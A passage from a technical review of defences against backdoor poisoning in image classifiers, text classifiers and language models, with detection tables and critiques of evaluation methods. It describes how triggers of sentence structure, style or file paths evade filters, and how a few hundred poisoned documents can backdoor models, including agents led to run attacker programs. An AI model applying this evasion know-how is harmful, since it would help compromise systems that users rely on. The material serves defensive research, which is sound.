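These tests used a different form of Narcissus from the one in *ASSET*. Each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so at a poisoning rate of 1% the attacker alters every image in the target class. Spectral signatures then has no clean images in that class to compare with the poisoned ones. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the default settings probably made several defences perform worse than they could have. But a defender facing an unknown attack has no examples of it to help choose better settings.

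### Comparing attacks that work equally well

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) report a result more favourable to defenders in *Pick your Poison*. When both attacks were about equally effective, a clean-label backdoor was slightly easier to detect than a dirty-label one.

Comparing equally effective attacks matters because a clean-label attack usually needs more poisoned images. If both attackers alter the same small number of images, the clean-label attack may barely work. A scanner would then find little, and the attack would look stealthy because the model had hardly learned a backdoor.

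Lukas and Kerschbaum used a scanner of their own based on trigger inversion. It first makes a repaired copy of the model with the help of trusted images. It then searches for a trigger that fools the original but not the copy, which helps to rule out natural weaknesses that both share. They tested it on BadNets and on a version that puts the same patch only on images of the target class, with their labels unchanged:

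| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | AUC of the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, wrong labels | 5 | 69% | 56% |
| BadNets, wrong labels | 20 | 99% | 80% |
| BadNets, correct labels | 750 | 60% | 81% |

The clean-label attacker had to alter 750 images to get a slightly lower success rate than the dirty-label attacker got with five, and the resulting model was much easier to identify as backdoored. The scanner doesn't use the training images, so this isn't a test of filters. But 750 images are 15% of a CIFAR-10 class, and a filter such as spectral signatures should also find poison more easily when it makes up that much of a class.

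The finding doesn't extend to every clean-label attack. The simple patch is inefficient because the network can mostly classify the images without it. A label-consistent attack removes that obstacle, and on ImageNet it succeeded 46% of the time while the scanner's AUC was only 55%. A dirty-label attack that succeeded 56% of the time was far easier to detect, with an AUC of 95%. These figures come from few models, but they suggest the opposite of the patch experiment. Narcissus also avoids the trade-off. In *ASSET*, it succeeded 99.7% of the time with 25 images, compared with 96.5% for BadNets with 2,500.

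### SCR and its clean reference images

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the best published results on a mixture of dirty-label and clean-label attacks. Their filter, Semantic Counterfactual Residualization, is designed to remove everything about an image that clean images of the same class can explain, and then looks for a pattern in what remains. The defender needs labelled reference images known to be clean, 30 per class by default.

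1. Train a network on the suspect data. Use one of its later layers to get a feature vector $h_i$ for each training image and a vector $h_j^r$ for each reference image.
2. Approximate each training image by a weighted average of the reference images with the same label. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are non-negative, add up to 1 and minimise
$$\Big\|h_i-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}h_j^r\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\alpha_{ij}^2,$$
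where the second term, whose strength is $\lambda$, discourages the filter from relying on only a few references.
3. Subtract this approximation from $h_i$. The difference, called the residual, is what the references can't explain.
4. For each class, model the residuals as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and the other shifted by a vector $u_c$. A class is suspicious if its shift is far larger than is typical of the other classes.
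5. In suspicious classes only, score each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of $u_c$. Flag images that score higher than the clean references would be expected to.

Fitting the weights separately for each image accounts for the variety within a class. Replacing the approximation with a plain average of the references lowered the true positive rate from 99.7% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

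The table gives SCR's true positive rates for all twelve attacks, with false positive rates in brackets:

| Attack and trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong labels** | | | |
| BadNets: fixed patch | 98.2% (1.0%) | 99.4% (0.5%) | 100% (0.1%) |
| Blended: faint overlay | 100% (1.1%) | 100% (0.6%) | 100% (0.2%) |
| BPP: altered colour depth | 100% (0.6%) | 100% (0.3%) | 100% (0.1%) |
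| FTrojan: change in image frequencies | 100% (2.1%) | 100% (0.2%) | 100% (0.1%) |
| SSBA: different for each image | 100% (1.4%) | 100% (0.4%) | 99.9% (0.5%) |
| WaNet: slight warping | 99.9% (1.4%) | 99.6% (0.1%) | 99.7% (0.0%) |
| Adap-Blend: overlay designed to blend in | 98.6% (3.6%) | 99.8% (0.6%) | 98.7% (0.3%) |
| TaCT: works on one class only | 99.8% (5.9%) | 100% (1.0%) | 100% (0.6%) |
| **Correct labels** | | | |
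| BAAT: changed attribute of the object | 100% (2.4%) | 100% (0.1%) | 100% (0.3%) |
| COMBAT: pattern from a trained generator | 100% (0.7%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Label-consistent | 100% (1.5%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| SIG: wavy stripes | 100% (1.7%) | Not tested | Not tested |

SCR flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets. Its false positives fall on the classes it marks as suspicious, so the low overall rates are a little misleading. In the BAAT test on CIFAR-10, it marked only the attacked class as suspicious. The false positive rate of 2.4% of all clean images therefore amounts to about 1,200 images from that class, more than a quarter of its clean images. About seven in ten of the images SCR removed were clean. The damage to the model was modest. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 attacks, accuracy on the target class after retraining was 93.0%, compared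 with 95.3% after perfect removal of the poison.

The total of twelve overstates the evidence on clean-label attacks, and Narcissus isn't among those tested. Results for three of the four clean-label attacks cover only CIFAR-10, because the attacks didn't reach an 80% success rate on the larger datasets. Poisoned images also made up at least about a tenth of the target class in every test, and half of it in some, whereas Narcissus poisons 0.5% of the target class on CIFAR-10. With so few poisoned images, SCR might be unable to estimate the shift, and the clean references might explain much of a pattern that imitates the natural features of the class.

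All twelve attacks were published before SCR, so its designers could prepare for them. They also tested an adaptive attack made specifically for SCR, but they report the results in an appendix and leave them out of the averages. Adap-Blend, which is in the table, targets older filters.

SCR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class, because it finds a suspicious class by comparing it with the others. Without this comparison, the false positive rate was between 47% and 63%. Another drawback is that SCR uses 30 reference images per class, which means 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Detection was worse with very few reference images.

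The gap between SCR and its competitors is uncertain. In this comparison, confusion training caught none of the Adap-Blend poison on CIFAR-10, but Gao and colleagues found that it caught 93.5% of the poison from the same attack at a lower poisoning rate. Yang, Huang and colleagues gave confusion training only 300 clean images, and according to *ASSET* the method needs at least 2,000.

### Which filters carry over

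The comparison also shows that some filters depend on wrong labels. One of them, PSBD, switches off parts of the network at random and looks for unusual shifts in its predictions. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 90% of the poison from each of the eight dirty-label attacks. Among the clean-label attacks, it caught 0.2% of the poison from BAAT, 2.6% from SIG and 14.1% from COMBAT. But it caught 95.8% from the label-consistent attack, perhaps because that attack's noise makes an image's content seem to conflict with its label.

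Beatrix and confusion training showed the reverse pattern. On CIFAR-10, they caught an average of 96% and 98% of the clean-label poison, but only 74% and 72% of the dirty-label poison. They also caught 95% and 91% of the poison from COMBAT, an attack that appeared after both filters. Beatrix relies on an unusual combination of active features, and confusion training relies on a trigger that the network can learn separately from the real features of the class, so neither needs an image to conflict with its label. Most clean-label backdoors meet these conditions, but Narcissus doesn't. Even for other attacks, success on one dataset may not carry over to another, since neither filter found any of the BAAT poison on Tiny ImageNet.

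ASSET and Telltale avoid these conditions by measuring how the model's response to each image changes during training, which may be harder for an attacker to disguise than an unusual feature vector. A fair test would use an optimised clean-label attack that was published after both filters and altered only a few dozen images.

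## Tests on text triggers made of sentence structure or writing style

The first text defences searched for words that looked out of place. They often weakened attacks that insert a rare word, but had almost no effect when the trigger was the grammatical form or style of a whole sentence. Detectors that examine a model's internal activations have done much better on these triggers. However, most of the evidence comes from small classifiers, and most tests use the same two triggers: one sentence pattern and an imitation of the Bible's style.

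### How ONION finds an inserted word

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed an input-level defence that deletes suspicious words instead of rejecting the whole input. It relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text. Fluent text usually has a low perplexity, and a random word in the middle of a sentence raises it. ONION works in four steps:

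1. Calculate the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence with GPT-2, a small language model.
2. Delete each word in turn, and calculate the perplexity $p_i$ of the sentence without word $i$.
3. Give each word the suspicion score $f_i=p_0-p_i$, which is high if the sentence becomes much more fluent without it.
4. Remove every word that scores above a threshold, and give the remaining text to the model.

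The defender can set the threshold on clean text alone, so ONION needs no examples of attacks.

One of the test reviews was "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", where "tq" is the trigger. Deleting "tq" lowers the perplexity by 211, and deleting "Jagger" lowers it by 86. ONION removes both the trigger and the name.

Across several attacks that insert words or sentences, ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on ordinary text by only one point. In one rare-word attack on film reviews, ONION removed the trigger from 76% of the poisoned inputs. The attack still succeeded on 18% of those inputs, and on all the inputs where ONION missed the trigger.

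The scores of triggers and other words overlap. In a clean review that praised a film's soccer action, "soccer" scored 86.90, slightly more than the trigger "mb" scored in another review. ONION removed at least one word from 29% of clean reviews, and most of the removed words were rare. This did little harm because a classifier can usually classify a review correctly with a word missing. A dataset filter that used the same test to discard whole examples would lose much more clean data.

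### Triggers with no odd word

Fanchao Qi led the work on *ONION* and on two attacks that avoid it. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger. They chose a pattern that was very rare in the training data, a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause, and used paraphrasing software to rewrite training examples in this form. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

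ONION can do little with the second sentence because no deletion makes it much more fluent, so no word stands out. Removing "when" makes it slightly less grammatical, and removing "child" makes it nonsensical. Even if ONION did remove a word, the two clauses would usually stay in the same order and could still activate the backdoor. The rewritten reviews had an average perplexity of 187, lower than the 224 of ordinary reviews.

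Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used writing style as the trigger instead. They rewrote reviews in five styles and chose the style of the Bible, which the attacked model could most easily tell apart from ordinary text. In one film review, "a stunning lyrical work" became "a mighty work of the lord". They also added a training objective that taught the model to recognise the style, which requires the attacker to control the training process. The extra objective raised the attack success rate only slightly, from 92.2% with poisoned data alone to 94.7%.

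Both studies tested ONION on film reviews with BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The table shows the attack success rate before and after ONION:

| Trigger | *Hidden Killer* | *Mind the Style of Text!* |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% → 40.3% | 100% → 24.6% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% → 81.3% | 100% → 30.9% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% → 98.0% | Not tested |
| Biblical style | Not tested | 94.7% → 94.6% |

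These attacks were new when ONION was tested on them, so the results show how it performed on kinds of trigger its designers hadn't prepared for. The designers later acknowledged that ONION has difficulty with such triggers.

Results for fixed sentences vary widely, although the inserted sentences were almost the same. Deleting one word of an inserted sentence leaves the rest in place, and the sentence may be fluent. A later paper, *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), found that the inserted sentence lowered the perplexity of film reviews by an average of 142, and that the attack still succeeded 95.5% of the time after ONION was applied. ONION is therefore not reliable against inserted sentences or whole-sentence rewriting.

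People also did badly at spotting the rewritten text. In each of the two attack studies, annotators looked at 40 poisoned and 160 ordinary reviews and marked those they thought a machine had altered. Their F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned reviews they marked with the share of marked reviews that were poisoned, was 9.9 out of 100 for sentence structure and 15.1 for biblical style. For inserted words and sentences, it was between 72 and 87.

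### Rewriting every input

Since the trigger is spread over the whole sentence, a defender could try to destroy it by rewriting the sentence. *Hidden Killer* reports two tests of this idea on film reviews. The first, which translated each input into Chinese and back into English, halved the success rate of the rare-word attack on BERT, from 100% to 49.9%, but lowered that of the syntactic attack only from 98.2% to 91.6%. The translation seems to have often kept the order of the clauses or some other feature that the model had learned.

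The second defence used the attacker's own paraphrasing software to put each input into a very common sentence structure. The syntactic attack then succeeded 62.0% of the time. The designers of this defence knew that the trigger was a sentence structure, which defenders facing an unseen attack would not know. Both defences also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary reviews, from 90.9% to 80.6% with translation and to 79.3% with the common structure. Qi, Li and colleagues call the defences impractical for this reason.

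### CUBE and the OpenBackdoor comparison

Cui and colleagues built OpenBackdoor, a toolkit for testing text attacks and defences under the same conditions. They also designed CUBE, a dataset filter that looks for poison in feature space, much as activation clustering does for images. CUBE has three steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, and record the vector by which it represents each example.
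2. Compress the vectors to ten dimensions and group them with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
3. Keep the largest group for each label and discard everything else.

The idea came from a plot of a model trained on film reviews, some of which were poisoned with a rare-word trigger. The poisoned reviews formed a separate group in the plot. The method does not refer to words, so it might also work for triggers that don't rely on a particular word.

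To compare the filters, Cui and colleagues poisoned 10% of the film reviews, filtered the data, and trained BERT on the remainder. BKI, one of the other filters, looks for words that strongly affect the model's output in many examples. STRIP checks, as it does for images, whether a prediction survives large changes. RAP adds a word that should make the model less confident about clean text but not about triggered text. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining:

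| Filter | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 77.3% |
| ONION | 29.9% | 49.8% | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| BKI | 15.8% | 33.6% | 88.5% | 81.6% |
| STRIP | 99.8% | 28.6% | 88.7% | 83.5% |
| RAP | 90.8% | 27.2% | 93.4% | 84.8% |
| CUBE | 15.9% | 24.0% | 45.6% | 22.4% |
| Perfect removal | 12.3% | 15.4% | 32.5% | 29.0% |

CUBE was the only filter that helped against sentence-structure and style triggers. It did better than perfect removal against style triggers, probably because of chance variation between training runs. With sentence-structure triggers, the attack succeeded 13 points more often than after perfect removal, so CUBE may have left some of the poison in the data.

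The conditions suited a clustering filter. The poisoned examples made up 10% of the data and all had the same label, so they made up close to a fifth of the examples with that label. Cui and colleagues also knew all four attacks when they designed CUBE. The comparison shows that one method can handle all four types of trigger, but it doesn't test that method on an unseen type.

### Success without a backdoor

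The last row of the table also casts doubt on how the studies measure these attacks. A model trained after perfect removal has never seen the trigger, yet it still gave the attacker's chosen label to 32.5% of the reviews with the trigger structure and 29.0% of those in biblical style. Some of the attack's apparent success therefore comes from the model misjudging badly rewritten reviews.

Rewriting a review can change its meaning, so in some cases the model may be right and the label wrong. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that style transfer changes the true label of some sentences. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, annotators checked 200 restyled reviews that had fooled an unpoisoned classifier, and only 49.5% still expressed the original sentiment. That sample exaggerates the problem, because reviews whose meaning has changed are more likely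 to be counted as fooling a classifier. But Cui and colleagues also found that rewritten reviews scored lower on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning (66 for structure and 59 for style) than reviews with an inserted word (93).

A success rate of 30% after filtering can thus mean that the filter worked perfectly. The unfiltered figures also overstate the backdoor's strength. With sentence-structure triggers, the poison raised the rate by about 54 points, from 32.5% to 86.1%.

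### Detectors that check activations

Attack success after retraining measures detection only indirectly. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured it directly for four input-level detectors and four types of trigger. The paper's own detector, NAS, uses clean text to set a normal range for each neuron's activation, defined as within three standard deviations of the average. It then counts how many neurons fall within their normal range for a new input and treats a low count as suspicious.

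They compared NAS with STRIP, RAP and DAN. The last of these comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, and flags inputs that lie far from clean ones in the model's intermediate layers. The table averages the AUC over four datasets, which contain two kinds of review, hate speech and news:

| Detector | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
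|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 53.5% | 51.7% | 50.7% | 51.7% |
| RAP | 66.1% | 74.6% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| DAN | 88.0% | 76.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| NAS | 97.5% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |

The two detectors that use internal activations did well on triggers made of sentence structure or style, while the two that measure how predictions change performed close to chance. DAN did even better on these triggers than on fixed sentences. NAS was weakest on sentence structure, with an AUC of 85.4% on hate speech.

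Yi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that NAS flags about 20% of clean inputs. If the detector rejected everything it flagged, it would reject too many clean inputs. Their full defence instead moves a flagged input's unusual activations back into a normal range and has the model answer, so a false alarm may do no harm.

### Results on a larger language model

In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested filters on four question-answering datasets for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. They poisoned a tenth of the data with answers that ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a combination of words, or biblical style, and none was based on sentence structure.

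Their filter, GradSentry, examines each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. It flags examples whose change to the model's output layer is spread over many directions rather than lying mostly in one. The comparison also included CUBE and GraCeFul, a filter from *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) that groups examples with similar gradients.

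All three filters caught poison triggered by biblical style about as well as poison triggered by rare words. GradSentry found all the poison in every test, and CUBE found at least 98%. GraCeFul found about 90% of the style poison on one dataset and at least 98.8% on the other three.

False alarms differed much more. When the trigger was biblical style, between 64% and 80% of the examples CUBE flagged were clean. On one dataset, CUBE discarded about a third of the clean data. Of the examples GradSentry flagged, at most 5% were clean on three datasets, but 45% were clean on the fourth.

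These results are weaker evidence about style triggers than they seem, because every attack added the same text to the answer. A filter that reacts to this text would catch the poison whatever the trigger was. GradSentry may be such a filter. The gradient it uses is a sum with one term for each token, or piece of text, that the model learns to produce, so a longer answer adds more terms and can spread the gradient over more directions even without a trigger. To separate the effect of the trigger from that of the added text, researchers would need attacks whose poisoned answers look as ordinary as the clean ones.

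In the same study, ONION failed even on the kind of trigger it was designed for. The rare-word attack still succeeded more than 91% of the time on three of the four datasets. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION couldn't stop inserted triggers in long film reviews either. Length may be part of the reason, because one odd word has less effect on the perplexity of a long text.

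### Are features better evidence than words?

A simple explanation for most of these results is that detectors based on the surface of a text fail on new triggers, while those based on features still work. This fits the results for ONION and BKI, which search for words, and for CUBE, DAN and NAS, but several results don't fit.

STRIP and RAP test how the model behaves when the text changes, rather than searching for trigger words, but they still did badly on sentence structure and style in most tests. RAP's results were also inconsistent. When Cui and colleagues used it on inputs instead of training data, it lowered the success rate of the syntactic attack to 31.6% but left the rare-word attack at 91.0%. Yi and colleagues, however, measured an AUC of only 59.9% for RAP on the same kind of trigger in the same collection of film reviews. In Cui and colleagues' test, RAP also reduced accuracy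 to 45.7% when there was no attack, so its success against the syntactic attack may partly come from flagging too many inputs.

Replacing words can also expose a trigger based on sentence structure. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) describes a detector that replaces the meaningful words in a sentence but keeps its structure. If the prediction stays the same, the structure is probably responsible. Like the common-structure defence in *Hidden Killer*, this method works on the text itself, but its designers knew which kind of trigger they were looking for.

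Access to the model's internals does not guarantee success either. Yan and colleagues found that syntactic triggers were relatively hard for model scanners to detect, including one that searches among a model's embeddings. A better explanation for the success of CUBE, DAN and NAS is that they look for an effect of the backdoor on the model, and many triggers can produce the same effect. This should help them detect an unfamiliar trigger, unless it is so subtle that the backdoor barely shifts the activations.

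### One sentence pattern and one style

The tests provide little evidence about such subtler triggers because researchers keep using the original ones. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) tests its defence on BERT with biblical style and a fixed sentence pattern, at a poisoning rate of 20%. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) still uses the same sentence pattern as *Hidden Killer*. A defence that passes these tests has been shown to handle only one structure and one style out of a very large number.

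The sentence pattern and the biblical style are also unusually conspicuous triggers. The attackers picked the pattern because it was rare and the style because the model could recognise it easily. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), which uses language models to write the poisoned text, points out that a distinctive style may make a stronger backdoor but is also easier to spot as an outlier. An attacker can choose a milder style in exchange for a somewhat weaker attack. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, the attack succeeded 72.3% of the time with the style of tweets, the least distinctive of the five styles.

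### Innocent text with the same structure or style

A trigger made of ordinary language can turn up in text nobody has tampered with. If it activates the backdoor there, users may notice the strange results. The usual check is the model's accuracy on ordinary text, which falls slightly. On ordinary film reviews, BERT was 91.7% accurate without a backdoor, 88.6% with a backdoor triggered by biblical style and 86.8% with one triggered by tweet style. But film reviews contain hardly any biblical prose, so this check can't show what the model would do with a real sermon.

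An experiment in *Hidden Killer* gives better evidence for sentence structure. *Hidden Killer* tested several patterns as triggers, including the most common one in the training data, which 32% of the reviews already had. With that trigger, the attack succeeded 88.9% of the time on text from the paraphrasing software. If the backdoor had activated as often on ordinary reviews with that pattern, accuracy should have fallen by about 14 points, assuming half of those reviews were negative. Accuracy was 86.6%, less than four points below its level with the rarest pattern.

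The model can't have relied on sentence structure alone, because it had seen many ordinary reviews with that structure and their correct labels. It probably also learned to recognise other signs of machine paraphrasing, such as typical word choices. Text paraphrased into the rarer pattern used in most tests may carry similar signs. Some detectors that seem to catch a syntactic trigger may therefore be picking up traces of the 2018 paraphrasing software, and they could do worse if the attacker's paraphrases were better written.

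Filters can also mistake genuine text for poison. CUBE keeps only the largest cluster of examples for each label, so it would discard genuine reviews that differed enough to form a smaller cluster, as reviews written in dialect or verse might. The false alarm rates from ordinary datasets don't measure this risk well. A better test would add a few hundred correctly labelled, genuine texts in an unusual style and count how many the filter removes.

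## Rare poison and poison spread across many sources

Detectors tend to miss more when an attacker uses less poison, measured either as a share of the training data or as a number of examples. Many published detection rates come from attacks that used more poison than they needed. An attacker can also divide the poison among many examples or contributors so that no single piece looks wrong.

The same number of poisoned examples is a smaller share of a larger dataset. A set of 250 poisoned examples is 0.5% of CIFAR-10, but only 0.00025% of a corpus with 100 million documents. Even a small share of a large corpus can be a lot of text, since 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or roughly a thousand novels. The share matters most for filters such as spectral signatures, which compare the examples in a class with each other. In language models, whether the attack works seems to depend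 more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share.

### Detection at the lowest rate that works

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* set the poisoning rate for each attack to about the lowest at which it still succeeded roughly 90% of the time. One scanner tested, MMBD, doesn't assume any particular kind of trigger. For each class, it searches for the input that the model assigns to that class with the widest margin over all other classes. A backdoor usually widens the margin for the attacker's target class, so MMBD raises an alarm if one class has an unusually wide margin.

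A weak backdoor may widen the margin too little to stand out, and a class with very distinctive natural features can have a wide margin without a backdoor. The researchers' own version, MMBD-CSO, uses ten clean images per class to learn the class's natural features and steers the search away from them. Any wide margin that remains should come mostly from a trigger.

The table shows how often each scanner detected four backdoors on CIFAR-10, first at the low rate and then at 10%:

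| Attack and trigger | Low rate | MMBD | MMBD-CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet: slight warping | 5% | 90% → 98% | 88% → 96% |
| IAD: pattern that depends on the image | 5% | 76% → 88% | 84% → 96% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 30% → 78% | 76% → 100% |
| BPP: altered colour depth | 1% | 0% → 66% | 36% → 88% |

Detection rose with the poisoning rate in every case, but by very different amounts. WaNet was already easy to detect at 5%. At 1%, BPP succeeded 99.6% of the time and MMBD never detected it. An attacker who can get that result by poisoning 500 images has no reason to poison 5,000, so a test at 10% overstates how well MMBD would do against a sensible attacker. The detection rates first published for MMBD, like those for UNICORN and BTI-DBF, came from much higher poisoning rates.

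The smaller differences may be due to chance, because each figure comes from scanning ten models five times each. A detection counted only if the scanner also named the right target class. MMBD raised a false alarm in 14% of scans of clean models, and MMBD-CSO in 4%.

The poisoning rate is a poor guide to which attacks are easier to detect. MMBD detected BadNets 82% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but detected the label-consistent attack only 30% of the time at 5%. Detection also depends on how many classes the trigger affects. The 90% detection rate for WaNet applies when the trigger makes the model assign images from every class to the target class. When the trigger worked on images from only one class, MMBD detected none of the backdoors at the same 5% poisoning rate, and MMBD-CSO detected 20%.

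An attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by adding more poison. The researchers started with a version of BadNets that worked on one class, in which mislabelled images with the trigger made up 0.1% of the data. MMBD-CSO detected it 96% of the time. They then put the trigger on images from other classes and kept the correct labels, which taught the model to ignore the trigger in those classes. When these extra images made up 0.3% of the data, detection fell to 46%, while the attack success rate fell only from 92% to 89%. A dataset filter might react differently, since it would have four times as many triggered images to find.

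### From no poisoned examples to fifty

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) varied the number of poisoned examples instead of setting a percentage. The study used adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recognise prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. The clean training set had 546 examples. Each poisoned example was a malicious prompt that began with a reference to a particular internet standard and was labelled "benign".

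Up to ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. On average, the attack succeeded 31% of the time with 15 examples, 73% with 20, and 94% with 24. With 18 to 22 examples, the results varied widely between training runs, partly because the model learned the trigger better from some malicious prompts than from others.

Lelle's scanner puts $m$ different phrases in front of malicious prompts, one phrase at a time. For each phrase $p$, it measures the share $r_p$ of malicious prompts that the adapter then calls benign. The suspicion score is the gap between the most effective phrase and the average:

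$$\text{gap}=\max_p r_p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p.$$

A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, but Lelle's full set of 21 phrases included it. Lelle therefore repeated the test twice, first without the trigger and then without any phrase that referred to an internet standard. The table gives the gap in percentage points for six adapters:

| Poisoned examples | Trigger included | Trigger removed | All similar phrases removed |
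|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 21.3 | 22.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 5.4 |
| 25 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 31.8 |
| 50 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 27.7 |

Removing the trigger from the set made almost no difference because the backdoor also responded to references to other internet standards, five of which remained. Removing those too weakened the signal considerably. In a larger test with 30 poisoned adapters, the gap missed none when the set included phrases similar to the trigger, but missed five when those phrases were removed. Those five adapters each had 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

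These detection rates are somewhat optimistic, because Lelle set the thresholds using the same adapters used to measure the rates, and only four of them were clean. The scanner also needs phrases that resemble the trigger. When Lelle used a trigger made of common English words, which none of the other phrases resembled, the gap score failed completely.

The scanner correctly passed the adapter trained on five poisoned examples, since the adapter had no working backdoor. But a filter that passed the same dataset would have missed five poisoned examples that could still do harm elsewhere. When Lelle used five poisoned examples with a 7-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 26% of the time on average and 58% in one run. A clean scan of a small model therefore doesn't show that the data is safe for a larger one.

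The scanner flagged the larger model's adapter trained with five poisoned examples, using the threshold from the smaller model. Another of Lelle's detectors, which measures how unevenly training has changed an adapter's weights, performed worse on the larger model, with an AUC of 65% compared with 100% on the smaller one.

### Why attack success can't replace a detection rate

Many studies of filters report only the attack success rate after filtering and retraining. It is tempting to read a rise in that figure as a fall in detection, but the two can move independently. Abad and colleagues applied spectral signatures to CIFAR-100 at four poisoning rates and averaged the results over several attacks and model architectures. The table compares their results with a hypothetical filter that always catches 90% of the poison:

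| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Left by a filter that catches 90% | Attack success with spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 25 | 41.4% |
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 63.5% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 250 | 79.6% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 95.3% |

The hypothetical filter catches the same share of the poison at every poisoning rate, but at 20% it misses four times as many poisoned images as the entire 0.5% attack contained. The attack success rate could therefore rise steeply while that share stays the same.

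A low success rate can be just as misleading. Without a defence, one attack, a faint overlay, succeeded only 37% to 51% of the time on three of the four architectures, averaged over the poisoning rates. If an attack succeeds 41% of the time after filtering, the filter may have removed much of the poison, or the attack may have been weak to begin with and the filter may have removed none. Abad and colleagues don't report success without a defence separately for each poisoning rate, so we can't tell which happened here. The mix of attacks also changed with the rate, because Narcissus was possible only at the two lower rates.

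Spectral signatures may really have got worse at the higher poisoning rates, for a reason unrelated to rare poison. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if a dirty-label attacker moves 2,500 images into one class, about 83% of that class is poisoned. The class average is then close to the poisoned images, and the clean images are about five times as far from it along the direction that separates the two groups. A filter that removes the images furthest from the average would remove the clean ones first. At a rate of 1%, the two groups would be the same size and equally far from the average, so the filter could not tell them apart by distance.

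Other defences followed different patterns. With Trap and Replace, attack success fell from 26.7% to 17.5% as the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%. To learn how detection depends on the poisoning rate, researchers need to count the poisoned and clean examples the filter flags at each rate. They also need to measure attack success without a filter to know whether the attack was working.

### A few hundred documents in a language model's training data

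In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays almost the same as the model and its training dataset grow. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, so larger datasets would need more poison. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets that grew with the model from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the research, puts the number of documents needed at 250.

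This is a problem for filters that depend on the poisoned share of the data. The same poisoned documents are about 43 times rarer in the largest dataset than in the smallest. Under the covariance condition for spectral signatures, they would need a shift in feature space about 6.6 times as large to stand out.

The experiments used simple, low-stakes backdoors that made the model produce nonsense. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* reports Anthropic's view that defenders have the advantage because they can recheck both the data and the trained model. But rechecking helps only if it can find a few hundred poisoned documents of an unknown kind.

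Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a much more dangerous backdoor, which made an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. One trigger was a rare string of characters. The other was a company's name in a file path, which could turn up in normal use without the attacker doing anything.

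At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the file-path trigger had a success rate of 92.7% on the largest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 13.1% on the smallest. The rare string had a success rate of 10.5% on the largest model. These figures count a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure for an agent that many people use, since the attacker needs only one success. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% rate. These rates therefore aren't directly comparable with those for image attacks, which usually count single attempts.

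Hu and colleagues also used much more poison than Souly and colleagues did. Their 0.1% rate amounts to 100 million tokens, far more than 250 documents of ordinary length contain. They also tried much lower rates, and the largest model still had a success rate just above zero at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. That is about 500 documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. The attack was weak at that rate, but success rose with model size in every configuration they tested.

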